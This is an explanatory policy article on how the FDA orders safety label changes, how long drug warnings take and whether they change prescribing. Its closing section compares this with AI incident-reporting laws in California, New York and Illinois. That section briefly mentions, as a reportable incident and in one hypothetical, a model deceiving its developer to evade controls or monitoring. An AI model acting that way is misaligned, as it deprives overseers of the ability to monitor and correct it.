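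The law also lets the FDA shorten the deadlines if it concludes that a label change is necessary to protect public health. Without such a decision, the usual 30 days for a response and 30 for discussion can apply even when the danger is grave. PhRMA asked the agency to clarify how it would handle the provision for shorter deadlines.

An appeal adds time that is harder to predict. The company must appeal within five days of receiving the order, and if it loses, it has another five days to take the dispute to a higher level of the FDA. Once the appeals end, it has 15 days to file the label. If a company received an order on day 75 and appealed on day 80, and the FDA rejected the appeal 30 days later, the company would have to file by day 125, and the new label would be online by about day 150.

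Patients who take generics, which account for most US prescriptions, may also have to wait longer for a new label. If the brand-name drug is still on sale, the FDA usually approves its new label before telling the generic manufacturers to copy it, and they then have 30 days to file a CBE-0 supplement. Even if the FDA notified them on the day it approved the brand's label, their filings could arrive as late as day 105 if the brand's manufacturer agreed, or day 135 after a full dispute.

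If the brand-name drug has left the market, the FDA sends its notification letters directly to the generic manufacturers. The FDA can therefore require a new warning even when no brand-name company remains to propose it, which partly fills the gap that the Supreme Court's generic-drug decisions exposed.

### When several companies' drugs share a risk

Drugs of the same type often carry the same danger, and a doctor who saw a warning on only one of them might wrongly conclude the others were safer. The FDA therefore tries to change all their labels together. Pink Sheet's *Safety Labeling Change Order Letters* (2011) described changes to large classes of drugs as one of the FDA's biggest problems under the 2007 law. Each company has its own right to reply, so a dozen companies may propose a dozen versions of the same warning.

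The FDA sends all the companies their letters on the same day. Under the 2025 draft, it would usually open a discussion with all of them automatically, and the letters would set one end date regardless of when each company responded. Staff compare the companies' proposals and choose the wording that best explains the risk, and they may use one company's wording. The FDA then sends this text to every company, and each must submit it before the discussion ends. The labels can differ only if there is a good scientific reason.

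The FDA aims to approve all the labels on the same day. If one company refuses the final wording, the FDA can order it to make the change without delaying the approvals for the others. If a company shows that its drug doesn't share the risk, the FDA can drop the requirement for that drug and continue with the rest.

FDA's *Safety Labeling Change Notification*, a template letter for makers of opioid drugs, including those that treat addiction, told them to add advice about naloxone, a medicine that reverses overdoses. The advice was to go in several parts of the label and in the Medication Guide for patients. For patients in addiction treatment, the new text urged doctors to "strongly consider" prescribing naloxone at the start of treatment and at each renewal. The companies had 30 days to respond and had to file prior approval supplements, so they had to wait for FDA's approval before using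 the proposed wording.

The letter extended the discussion in advance to February 17, 2021, and left open the possibility of further extensions. FDA advisory committees had discussed patients' need for naloxone 26 months earlier, on December 17 and 18, 2018. The legal deadlines did not shorten the part of those 26 months that passed before the FDA sent the letter. Part of the delay also came from coordination among companies, since a company with the only drug of its kind would not have had to wait for competitors.

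PhRMA argued that a common end date is unfair to a company that files a rebuttal, because the company has less time to write a new label if the FDA rejects its argument. This objection is weak if the common date is day 60 or later, because a company that sends its rebuttal on day 30 would still have at least the 30 days of discussion it would have had under its own end date. The objection would be stronger if the FDA refused to extend the discussion after changing the wording near the end.

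PhRMA was also concerned that the FDA might order a company to use wording that a competitor had drafted. That could be a problem if the competitor's drug differed in an important way, and the company might not see the data behind the wording. But the FDA has to choose one version if it wants similar drugs to have similar warnings.

The Association for Accessible Medicines, which represents generic manufacturers, pointed out that the draft has no separate procedure for biosimilars, which are close copies of biological products. The association wants the FDA to approve the original product's label first and then give the biosimilar manufacturer 30 days to follow, as the agency does with generics. This would avoid temporary differences between the labels, but patients taking the biosimilar would get the warning later.

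### How often the FDA has issued orders

The FDA's *Safety Labeling Change Orders* lists all 70 order letters that the agency's drug center issued between July 30, 2008, and March 2, 2026, about four a year. The first two went to Amgen for its anemia drugs, and later ones covered well-known brands such as Zyprexa, Advair, Plavix and Prozac. Most orders came in bursts. The FDA issued 22 in 2013, including ten on May 10 for medicines containing codeine or a closely related opioid. It has issued six since the start of 2018.

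Fifty-two of the 70 letters concerned generics. This doesn't necessarily mean that generic manufacturers resist warnings more than brand-name companies do, because the FDA can also issue an order when a company fails to reply. The law covers drugs that are no longer on sale, and a company with an old, unused approval may have little reason to watch for letters about it. The only order of 2025 went to a company called ANDA Repository, named after the abbreviation for a generic drug application. The list doesn't give the reason for each order, so not all 70 should be counted as disputes over a warning.

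In its draft guidance, the FDA expects orders to be rare and requires its staff to consult senior managers before issuing one. Companies also have good reasons to agree to a label change before the FDA orders it. Refusing delays the change by about a month at most, unless the company appeals or the FDA extends the discussion, and the FDA decides the wording in the end. The order also becomes public, with an explanation of why the company's response was inadequate, which a lawyer for an injured patient would find useful.

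A small number of orders could mean that the power works well, because companies may agree to changes they would have resisted before 2007. It could also mean that the FDA avoids confrontation and accepts weaker warnings. To distinguish these explanations, outsiders would need to compare the wording in the FDA's first letters with the labels it finally approved, but they can rarely see the letters.

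### Letters that stay secret

The FDA treats a notification letter to a single company as confidential commercial information and doesn't publish it. It may publish a letter that went to several companies, as it did with the opioid template. It publishes all its orders, as well as the labels it approves for brand-name drugs and biological products. The staff manual allows about four business days to check an order for confidential material and put it online.

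If only one company is involved, the public may therefore hear nothing until about day 75, when the FDA approves the new label or orders the change. Until then, the company knows that the FDA believes doctors need a warning, but doctors may not know this. The FDA can still issue a public safety notice. If the company's rebuttal persuades the FDA to drop the change, the FDA approves no new label and issues no order, and the disagreement may never become public.

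The Yale Collaboration for Regulatory Rigor, Integrity, and Transparency has asked the FDA to publish notification letters routinely, with any confidential details removed, Al-Faruque reports. It argued that the usual contents of a letter, such as the source of the information and the proposed wording, are not inherently confidential. It also asked the agency to summarize its assessment in each letter and to give a public explanation whenever it extends a discussion.

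The group had examined earlier safety signals from FAERS, the FDA's database of adverse event reports. It found that none of the regulatory actions on those signals was supported by a publicly accessible evaluation in Sentinel, the FDA's network of insurance and medical records. The FDA may have had other good evidence for its actions, but doctors could not use Sentinel results to judge how strong the evidence was.

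PhRMA asked the FDA not to announce notification letters or orders until the whole process is over, including any appeal. It argued that an early announcement makes the decision look final, harms the product's reputation and leaves the company with no meaningful chance to reply before the public learns that its label must change.

Publishing notification letters could lead some patients to stop a useful drug because of a proposed warning that the FDA later withdraws after reading the company's rebuttal. Publishing the rebuttal beside the letter would reduce this problem, though many people would probably see only the headline. The concern is much weaker for orders, because before the FDA issues one, the company has had 30 days to respond and, if it replied, a chance to discuss its objections. Keeping the order secret during an appeal would leave doctors without a warning that the FDA had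 already considered twice.

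## How long new warnings have taken, and whether they changed behaviour

The deadlines in the 2007 law start when the FDA sends a company its letter. By then the drug has often been on sale for years. A new label also protects patients only if doctors or patients change what they do. Studies of how long warnings take have produced much firmer results than studies of whether they change behaviour.

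### Years from approval to a serious warning

Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, searched 26 annual editions of the Physicians' Desk Reference, a compendium of drug labels, for boxed warnings added after a drug first appeared there. Of 548 new drugs approved from 1975 to 1999, 45 gained such a warning and 16 left the market for safety reasons. Five did both, so the total was 56 drugs, or about 10 percent.

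Lasser and colleagues estimated that a drug has a 20 percent chance of getting a new boxed warning or being withdrawn from the market within 25 years. A simple count gives half that, because many of the drugs had been on sale for much less than 25 years and had less time for either to happen. For example, 5 of 100 drugs might gain a boxed warning in their first ten years. If only 30 of the others have been on sale for another ten years, and 3 of those gain a warning in that time, a simple count gives 8 percent. The researchers' survival method multiplies the chances of avoiding a warning in each decade (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855), which gives a risk of 14.5 percent over 20 years. The FDA said that their analysis overstated the problem, according to *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002).

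Half of the withdrawals came within two years of a drug's introduction, but it took seven years for half of all the changes to appear. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), a later study with longer follow-up, covered 748 drugs approved from 1975 to 2009. Half of the boxed warnings appeared only after 12 years on the market, The Hospitalist reported. The 12-year figure leaves out withdrawals, which tend to come early, and longer follow-up picks up more of the late warnings, so the difference doesn't mean that the FDA had become slower.

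Studies that also count less drastic safety events find more events, and find them sooner after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) counted the FDA's public safety notices as well as boxed warnings and withdrawals. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* also counted any new entry in the warnings and precautions section. It covered cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, based on indirect evidence of benefit.

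| Study | Drugs | Events counted | Share of drugs affected | Delay after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasser and colleagues | 548, approved 1975–1999 | New boxed warnings and withdrawals | 10% (an estimated 20% over 25 years) | 7 years for half of all changes |
| Downing and colleagues | 222, approved 2001–2010 | The same, plus FDA safety notices | 32% | Median of 4.2 years to the first event |
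| *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs* | 52 cancer drugs, approved 2011–2020 | The same, plus new warnings and precautions | 69% | Median of 2.2 years to the first event |

Even for the same group of drugs, the share affected can depend on what counts as a safety outcome. *Postmarket Safety Outcomes for New Molecular Entity (NME) Drugs* (Pinnow, Amr and colleagues, 2018) counted every safety-related label update, which is why its share was as high as 70 percent. *Correlates of Labeling Changes and Serious Safety Outcomes for New Molecular Entities* (Pinnow, 2016), a dissertation on the same 278 drugs, identified a serious outcome for only 35 of them, or 13 percent.

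Drug labels also keep gaining warnings after approval. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* followed 37 cancer drugs approved between 1997 and 2013. Their first labels had an average of 5.1 warnings and precautions, and ten years later the average was 8.5. All but two of the drugs gained at least one new warning.

Several studies link faster approval with more warnings later. Downing and colleagues found that drugs with accelerated approval had 2.2 times the rate of safety events of other drugs, and drugs that the FDA approved close to its review deadline had 1.9 times the rate. A 2014 study compared drugs approved before and after a 1992 law meant to speed up reviews. During up to 16 years of follow-up, 21.2 per 100 of the earlier drugs gained a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 26.7 per 100 of the later ones. Its researchers could not show that the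 law caused the difference. Fast approvals often go to drugs for grave illnesses, and these drugs may be more toxic, which could also explain the later warnings. In Downing and colleagues' data, however, the drugs with the shortest reviews, under 200 days, had fewer safety events.

### Where the years go

A long delay could mean that nobody noticed the harm, or that people noticed it but disagreed about it. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* gives some evidence that the harm went unnoticed. It examined a small set of very serious reactions found between 1997 and 2019. Doctors and researchers published the first reports a median of 7.5 years after approval. Thirteen of the products received new warnings, 12 of them boxed. In 10 of those cases, the warning came in the same year as the first published report or the year after.

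The full dispute process under the 2007 law takes about 115 days without extensions or appeals, so abolishing it would shorten a seven-year delay by less than 5 percent. However, the cases were hand-picked, and publication comes later than the first suspicion of a harm. Merck's scientists, for example, were discussing the bone problem with Fosamax about two decades before its warning appeared.

Part of the delay comes from collecting reports. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* looked at rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug that can cause severe muscle breakdown. The proportional reporting ratio showed a signal five to seven months after US sales began. If every report had reached the FDA within 15 days of the reaction, the signal would have appeared four to seven months earlier, almost as soon as sales began. The legal 15-day limit doesn't ensure such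 prompt reporting, because it starts only when the company learns of the reaction. The muscle risk was already on the label, which may have made doctors more likely to report it.

The same study gives dates for three harms that were missing from the original labels:

| Drug and harm | On sale | First FDA advisory | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telithromycin (an antibiotic), severe liver injury | April 2004 | January 2006 | June 2006 |
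| Exenatide (a diabetes drug), pancreatitis | April 2005 | October 2007 | January 2008 |
| Varenicline (a drug to help people stop smoking), suicidal behavior | 2006 | November 2007 | January 2008 |

The labels changed two to five months after the advisories, whereas the advisories for telithromycin and exenatide came 21 and 30 months after the drugs went on sale. All three labels changed before the FDA's power to order changes took effect in March 2008. Three drugs are too few to establish a typical delay, but the FDA and companies could sometimes agree quickly without that power.

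Delays can also occur when regulators already know about a harm from a similar drug. Lasser and colleagues found that timolol, a heart drug known as a beta-blocker, gained a boxed warning in 1983 about the danger of stopping it suddenly. Two other beta-blockers, metoprolol and atenolol, got the warning in 1985 and 1987, and three more still had no such warning. The label of the antifungal ketoconazole gained a boxed warning about a life-threatening interaction with the allergy drug terfenadine a year before terfenadine's own label did, so a doctor who checked only the terfenadine label in the meantime would have missed it.

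The FDA is better placed than any one company to spot these gaps, which may partly explain why it prompted nearly all the boxed warning changes among the drugs approved in 2008. In *Sources of Evidence Triggering and Supporting Safety-Related Labeling Changes*, label changes across a whole class of drugs triggered 17.5 percent of the new safety issues in boxed warnings and warnings and precautions.

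### Notices and letters that come before the label

The FDA can warn the public about a risk before a drug's label changes by issuing a Drug Safety Communication, a notice for doctors and patients that describes the concern and often includes advice on what to do about it. By 2019 it had issued more than 250, according to *Multimodal Analysis of FDA Drug Safety Communications* (2019). Doctors may also receive a Dear Health Care Provider letter about a new risk, usually from the drug's manufacturer.

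Letters to health professionals are a common way to warn about new drug risks. A study of 174 biological products approved in the United States or the European Union between 1995 and 2007 found that regulators took 82 safety actions on 41 of them. HealthDay reported that 46 of the actions were such letters, 19 were boxed warnings and none was a withdrawal.

A notice or letter can go out while the FDA and the company are still reviewing the evidence. According to the Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy, before deciding whether to change the label too, the FDA considers how serious the harm is compared with the drug's benefits, how large the risk is, how strong the evidence is that the drug causes the harm, how many people take the drug and whether they have alternatives. An early notice gives people more time to avoid a harm, but the FDA may later revise or withdraw its advice.

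These channels also make it hard to study the effect of labels. If doctors hear about a risk from a newspaper in January, a letter in March and a label in May, researchers can't tell from a fall in prescriptions over the year which of the three the doctors acted on.

### Cisapride and troglitazone

Two drugs from the 1990s became standard examples of warnings that didn't work. One was cisapride, a treatment for nighttime heartburn in adults. Many pediatricians also prescribed it to infants with reflux, and 24 infants reportedly died, according to Lasser and colleagues. The drug could cause a fatal disturbance of the heart rhythm, particularly in patients who had certain other illnesses or took certain other medicines. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened the boxed warning to say that such patients should not take cisapride, and the manufacturer sent a letter to doctors.

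Walter Smalley and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2000 on cisapride use in two managed care organizations and one state's Medicaid program. In the year before the labeling change, 26, 30 and 60 percent of cisapride users in the three groups had a condition or another prescription that made the drug unsafe for them. In the year after, 24, 28 and 58 percent did. The number of users fell by about 10 percent, so some doctors may have become more cautious about cisapride in general, but they did little to avoid prescribing it to the patients most at risk. Normal US sales of cisapride ended in 2000.

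One likely reason is that the doctor prescribing cisapride needed to know everything else the patient was taking, including drugs that other doctors had prescribed. The list of unsafe combinations was also long.

Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, could destroy the liver. Under its label, doctors were supposed to test patients' liver enzymes before treatment and regularly afterward, so that they could stop the drug at the first sign of damage. David Graham of the FDA and several colleagues studied whether patients got these tests and published the results in JAMA in 2001. Before the FDA recommended testing, 15 percent of patients had a test at the start of treatment. After four rounds of increasingly strict recommendations, 45 percent did. But in every period, fewer than 5 percent of patients had all the recommended tests by their third month on the drug. Troglitazone left the US market in 2000.

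The warning clearly changed what many doctors did on the first day, but a monitoring plan fails if the doctor or the patient forgets one of the later tests. If a patient has a one-in-three chance of getting each test, and one test doesn't affect the next, only 1 patient in 27 will get three in a row. Better compliance might not have solved the problem, since even a careful doctor can miss an injury that develops quickly between two tests.

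### Two notices about zolpidem

Zolpidem, sold as Ambien, is a sleeping pill. Women tend to have more of it left in their blood the next morning than men, which can make driving dangerous. On January 10, 2013, the FDA issued a Drug Safety Communication recommending lower doses. It halved the recommended starting dose for women, from 10 mg to 5 mg for ordinary tablets. The FDA required the label changes on April 19, according to *Zolpidem prescribing practices before and after Food and Drug Administration required product labeling changes* (Norman, Fixen and colleagues, 2017). On May 14, the FDA issued another notice confirming the new label and warning people not to drive the day after taking the extended-release version.

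The January notice received a great deal of news coverage and the May notice much less. *Social Media Impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Drug Safety Communication* records that someone added the new dose to Wikipedia's zolpidem article on January 10, with a citation to CBS News.

Kesselheim, Donneyong and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in prescribing and healthcare resource utilization after FDA Drug Safety Communications*, used insurance records in which more than 80,000 patients a month received zolpidem. Use of the lower-dose forms rose by 30 percent after the FDA's January notice. Neither doses nor use of the extended-release version changed after the May notice. New prescriptions were already falling before the notices and continued to fall at the same rate. The Duke-Margolis center concluded that notices and publicity can affect doctors and patients more than the label itself.

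That conclusion is plausible, but zolpidem is an imperfect test of it. The May notice largely repeated the advice from January, so a doctor who had already halved the dose had nothing left to change. The advice about driving was new, but patients could follow it without changing their prescriptions, so pharmacy records can't show how many did.

*Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation* (Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues, 2022) found that the total amount of zolpidem dispensed, measured in standard daily doses, was almost 18 percent higher than expected over the 11 months after January 2013, even though patients moved to weaker tablets. For example, a patient who went from thirty 10 mg tablets to ninety 5 mg tablets would be using a lower-dose form but would have 450 mg at home instead of 300 mg. The researchers had to use an earlier period in the United States as their comparison,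 so part of the increase may have had other causes.

The notices were meant to prevent accidents and injuries. Geller, Zhou and colleagues, in *Changes in emergency department visits for zolpidem-attributed adverse drug reactions* (2020), looked for an effect on emergency visits at a national sample of 60 hospitals from 2010 to 2017. Visits per prescription fell by about 7 percent every six months until 2014, then rose by about 14 percent every six months, but neither trend was statistically significant. There was no change for three antidepressants that doctors also prescribe for insomnia.

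The notices can't have caused much of a decline that began three years before them. The sample contained only 644 zolpidem cases over eight years, about 80 a year, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It may also have left out visits for drowsy-driving crashes unless the doctor blamed the drug. Geller and colleagues suggested that the FDA may need to repeat such warnings for them to have a lasting effect.

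Doctors and patients may not have discussed the FDA's safety notices much. *Multimodal Analysis of FDA Drug Safety Communications* combined surveys and interviews with studies of news and social media. Important parts of the FDA's messages about zolpidem did not spread fully, and poor communication between doctors and patients limited what patients learned.

Zolpidem use changed much more after France began requiring doctors in 2017 to prescribe the drug on special secure forms. Caillet, Rousselet and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence of zolpidem use in France halved after secure prescription pads implementation*, compared the six months before the rule with the six months after it. The share of adults using zolpidem fell from 2.79 to 1.48 percent. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, but the fall was large and the interval short. Doctors can't prescribe the drug without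 the form, so the rule is harder to overlook than a warning. The form also burdens patients who need the drug and use it safely.

### The average effect of a warning

Morrow and colleagues tested whether zolpidem and cisapride were unusual by examining 24 advisories that regulators in Canada, Denmark, the United Kingdom and the United States issued from 2009 to 2015. For each advisory, they predicted the following year's drug use from the previous two years of prescriptions, leaving out the month of the advisory. They compared the prediction with actual use, and did the same for a country without the advisory or for an earlier period.

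Suppose the trend predicts 1,000 prescriptions a month after an advisory and doctors write 900, 10 percent fewer than predicted. If prescriptions in the comparison country were 2 percent below their predicted level, the researchers would attribute a fall of 8 percent to the advisory.

After the 20 advisories that didn't concern doses, drug use fell by an average of 5.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 0.7 to 10.9 percent). It fell by more than 10 percent after five of them. Before adjustment for the comparison group, US prescriptions for pioglitazone, a diabetes drug, were 29 percent below the predicted level after a 2011 advisory about bladder cancer. Prescriptions for methylphenidate, which treats attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, were 5.5 percent above their predicted level after an advisory about sexual side effects.

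Advisories that told doctors to change their prescribing seemed to have more effect, with an average fall of 11 percent compared with 4 percent for the others. But only five advisories gave such advice, and the difference could have been due to chance. An earlier review of British warnings, which Morrow and colleagues discuss, found larger changes, of 34 percent when regulators recommended restricting a drug's use and 11 percent when they only asked doctors to be aware of a risk. But many of the studies in that review concerned just four classes of medicine, and researchers may have been more likely to publish striking results, so the 5.8 percent figure is probably closer to the effect of an ordinary warning.

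A warning can work even if prescriptions fall only slightly. If a new risk affects only the 2 percent of patients who have kidney disease, total prescriptions should fall by at most 2 percent, even if every doctor follows the advice. A large fall would mean that many other patients had lost a useful drug. To judge a warning, researchers need to know who stopped taking the drug, what they took instead and whether they were better off.

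The Duke-Margolis center found few studies of patients' health after a label change, or of changes outside the boxed warning. *Impact of Safety-Related Regulatory Action on Clinical Practice*, a review of 50 articles, found that most concerned just three subjects: cisapride, a type of contraceptive pill and a type of antidepressant. None of the articles could rule out other explanations for its results. Pharmacy records usually show only the prescriptions that patients filled, so researchers using them can't tell whether a doctor stopped prescribing a drug or a patient decided not to buy it. The FDA also can't randomly withhold a warning from half of the country to measure its effect. *The impact of post‐market regulatory safety advisories* (Puil, Lexchin and colleagues, 2019) is a plan for a systematic review whose main question was whether warnings make patients safer.

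### The varenicline warning that the FDA removed

Varenicline, sold as Chantix, helps people stop smoking. After reports of suicidal thoughts and changes in behavior among its users, the FDA required a boxed warning in 2009. Use of the drug then fell considerably. The Duke-Margolis center notes that use of nicotine patches and similar products stayed about the same, so smokers who avoided varenicline may not have replaced it with anything.

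The reports were difficult to interpret because giving up nicotine can itself cause depression and agitation, and smokers have higher rates of mental illness than other people. The FDA required a large trial to settle the question. The trial randomly assigned 8,144 smokers, about half of them with a history of psychiatric illness, to varenicline, bupropion (another anti-smoking drug), nicotine patches or a placebo. The results, published in 2016, showed no significant increase in serious psychiatric reactions with varenicline compared with patches or placebo. The FDA removed the boxed warning that December, more than seven years after adding it.

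In the same trial, about 22 percent of the varenicline group stayed off cigarettes from week 9 through week 24, compared with 16 percent on patches and 9 percent on a placebo. By those figures, if the warning led 1,000 smokers to use patches instead of varenicline, about 60 fewer would have quit for that period, and about 130 fewer if they used nothing. Smoking is so dangerous that even a modest drop in quitting could easily outweigh the harm the FDA was trying to prevent.

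The warning may still have been reasonable in 2009, when the FDA had alarming reports and no trial large enough to check them. Even in the later trial, only about 2,000 people took varenicline, so by the rule of three, a reaction that none of them had could still affect as many as 1 user in 680. But case reports were enough to add the warning, while removing it took a trial with thousands of people. When removing a warning takes so much more evidence than adding one, some mistaken warnings will last for years.

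### Antidepressants and young people

The dispute over antidepressants is harder to resolve because the original evidence of harm came from randomized trials. In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 short trials with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4 percent of those on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2 percent of those on a placebo. That is about one extra case for every 50 young people treated. No one in the trials died by suicide. That October the FDA told manufacturers to add a boxed warning, and in 2007 it extended the warning to adults up to age 24.

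Critics argue that the warning frightened families and doctors away from treatment. Christine Lu and colleagues studied records from 11 US health plans in a 2014 BMJ paper. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31 percent below the earlier trend among adolescents and 24 percent below it among young adults. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a stand-in for suicide attempts, were 22 percent above the trend among adolescents and 34 percent above it among young adults, but suicides did not change. Stephen Soumerai and colleagues reviewed the research in Health Affairs in 2024 and concluded that the warnings had probably contributed to more suicide deaths among young people.

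Defenders of the warning reply that those poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts. Soon after Lu's study appeared, Catherine Barber and colleagues pointed out in the BMJ that many attempts involve other drugs or methods and that more direct measures showed no similar rise. The warning also told doctors to watch young patients closely when they started treatment, rather than to withhold treatment. If doctors stopped prescribing without offering therapy or follow-up visits, the fault may lie partly in how they and the press interpreted the warning.

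There is fairly strong evidence that young people received fewer antidepressants, but much weaker evidence that this caused more suicides. Suicide rates rise and fall for many reasons, and the studies have no comparable group of young Americans who never heard the warning. Both sides could be partly right, since the drugs may cause suicidal thoughts in a small number of patients in the first weeks, while a larger number who go untreated may stay depressed for longer. The 2004 trials can't show which effect is greater, because they lasted only a few months and everyone in them was under regular medical supervision.

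## What the law requires AI developers to report after release

A drug company must report each serious and unexpected reaction to the FDA within 15 days, whether or not it believes its drug was the cause. California's law on frontier AI models also sets a 15-day deadline, but it covers far fewer events. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws with shorter deadlines. OpenAI and other developers have signed a European Union code of practice that has its own deadlines.

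The state laws deal mainly with incidents that have already happened. If a researcher finds a dangerous ability in a model that is in use but has not yet hurt anyone, none of the three laws requires the developer to correct the system card. The European code calls for a correction, but the developer sends it to a regulator and may publish only a summary.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

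The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers of general-purpose models whose training uses more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and this leads to death or bodily injury;
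- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury;
- the model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

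These thresholds exclude many events that most people would call serious. If thieves copied a model's weights and used the model to steal $200 million from banks, the developer would probably have nothing to report, provided the thefts caused no injuries or larger loss. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider definition that covers stolen weights even if the only result is damage to property. But that definition helps decide which employees the law protects, and doesn't add to what the developer must report.

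A single death may not be reportable either. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide, the developer has to report it only if it counts as "loss of control," which the law doesn't define. A chatbot that gives a terrible answer to a user's question is arguably still under its developer's control. By contrast, a drug maker must report even one unexpected death associated with its drug.

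New York and Illinois use the same four categories. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to resemble California's law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

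### Deadlines in the three states

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | Learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
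| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Whether a reporting deadline runs from discovering an incident or from reasonably believing one occurred can matter more than the number of days allowed. Suppose a developer's staff find logs on March 1 that give them good reason to think a model has deceived the company's monitors, and they confirm it on March 11. In New York and Illinois the report is due by March 4. In California it is due by March 16 if finding the logs counts as discovery, or by March 26 if discovery requires confirmation. SB 53 doesn't settle which date counts.

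The National Law Review advises developers subject to New York's law not to assume they can wait for an investigation to end before reporting. It recommends recording when staff learned the relevant facts, who assessed them and when the company decided whether to report. Those records would help show whether the company met the deadline.

All three laws also have a 24-hour rule. If a developer finds that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within a day. The rule doesn't cover other dangers, however grave. If a tester finds that a model will give working instructions for a nerve agent, for example, that finding alone doesn't fit any of the four categories of critical safety incident.

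California's lawmakers had earlier passed a faster deadline, 72 hours for incident reports, in SB 1047, a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The bill would also have required shutdown mechanisms and extensive testing, so the veto is weak evidence that the reporting deadline was unworkable. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same 72-hour deadline.

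The reports can be very short. A developer gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. On the California and New York forms, the developer also states whether the incident involved its internal use of the model. The developer may amend its report if it learns more, but none of these incident-reporting rules requires it to. Drug companies, by contrast, must follow up on their urgent reports.

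The penalties in the table apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but these laws set no fine for those that don't. Few small companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations today, but more will if computing gets cheaper.

New York is preparing to enforce its law. The state has opened an online portal for filings, and large developers must register by January 1, 2027, the National Law Review reports. On November 17, 2026, the state's Attorney General announced a unit dedicated to AI enforcement.

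### Who can read the reports

The public can't obtain incident reports from any of the three states through a records request. The California Legislature justified its exemption by finding that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason for secrecy while, for example, attackers could still exploit the weakness described in a report. But the exemption has no end date, so it also covers reports about weaknesses the developer fixed years ago.

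Each state will produce an annual report with anonymized and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. California's reports are due to begin on January 1, 2027, New York's on January 1, 2028, and Illinois' by January 1, 2029. If a company reports an incident to California in mid-January 2027, just after the first annual report, the incident may not appear in one until January 2028. Because there are so few frontier developers, even a brief description could identify the company, and the state may have to leave out much of the useful detail.

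Officials may pass individual reports to other parts of government. Members of the public can file reports through the same system, so it slightly resembles the FDA's MedWatch program. The states must review developers' reports but may ignore those from everyone else. A researcher who finds a fault that a developer denies therefore has no guarantee that an official will read their report.

These systems could help a state notice a pattern across several companies, but they do little to help a hospital or school find out whether the model it already uses has a newly discovered fault. The developer would have to publish that information itself.

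### No duty to revise the transparency report

In all three states, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report lists basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card with this information satisfies the requirement.

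After release, the laws don't require the developer to keep its report on the model accurate. Suppose a company releases a model in January and reports that it gives little help to someone making a biological weapon. In April, outside researchers connect the model to laboratory software and find that it gives expert-level help. Nobody has used the model to make a weapon. The researchers' finding is not a critical safety incident, and the company has not deployed a new version, so it can leave the January report unchanged.

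The company might respond by adding a filter that blocks questions about dangerous biology. This probably wouldn't require a new report, because the underlying model would be the same. If the company instead retrained the model extensively, it would have to publish a new report when it released the result. A developer can therefore avoid publishing a new report by leaving a dangerous model unchanged.

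The developer also has some control over what counts as a substantial modification. Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It must also explain how they decide when a change is big enough to need a new transparency report. Illinois's framework requirement begins in 2028. The states don't set a numerical threshold for a substantial modification, such as a certain rise in a test score or a certain amount of extra training.

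Other provisions could occasionally force a correction. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that repeated the January assessment to customers in May, knowing it was wrong, would probably break this rule. It is less clear whether leaving the old report online would. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the January assessment may qualify. Federal drug regulations avoid this uncertainty by requiring companies to update labels that have become inaccurate.

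A large developer must also follow its own framework. If it promises there to revise a system card within 30 days of finding a serious new risk, it could be fined for breaking that promise. But the developer does not have to make such a promise, and it can remove one later if it publishes the changed framework and its reasons within 30 days.

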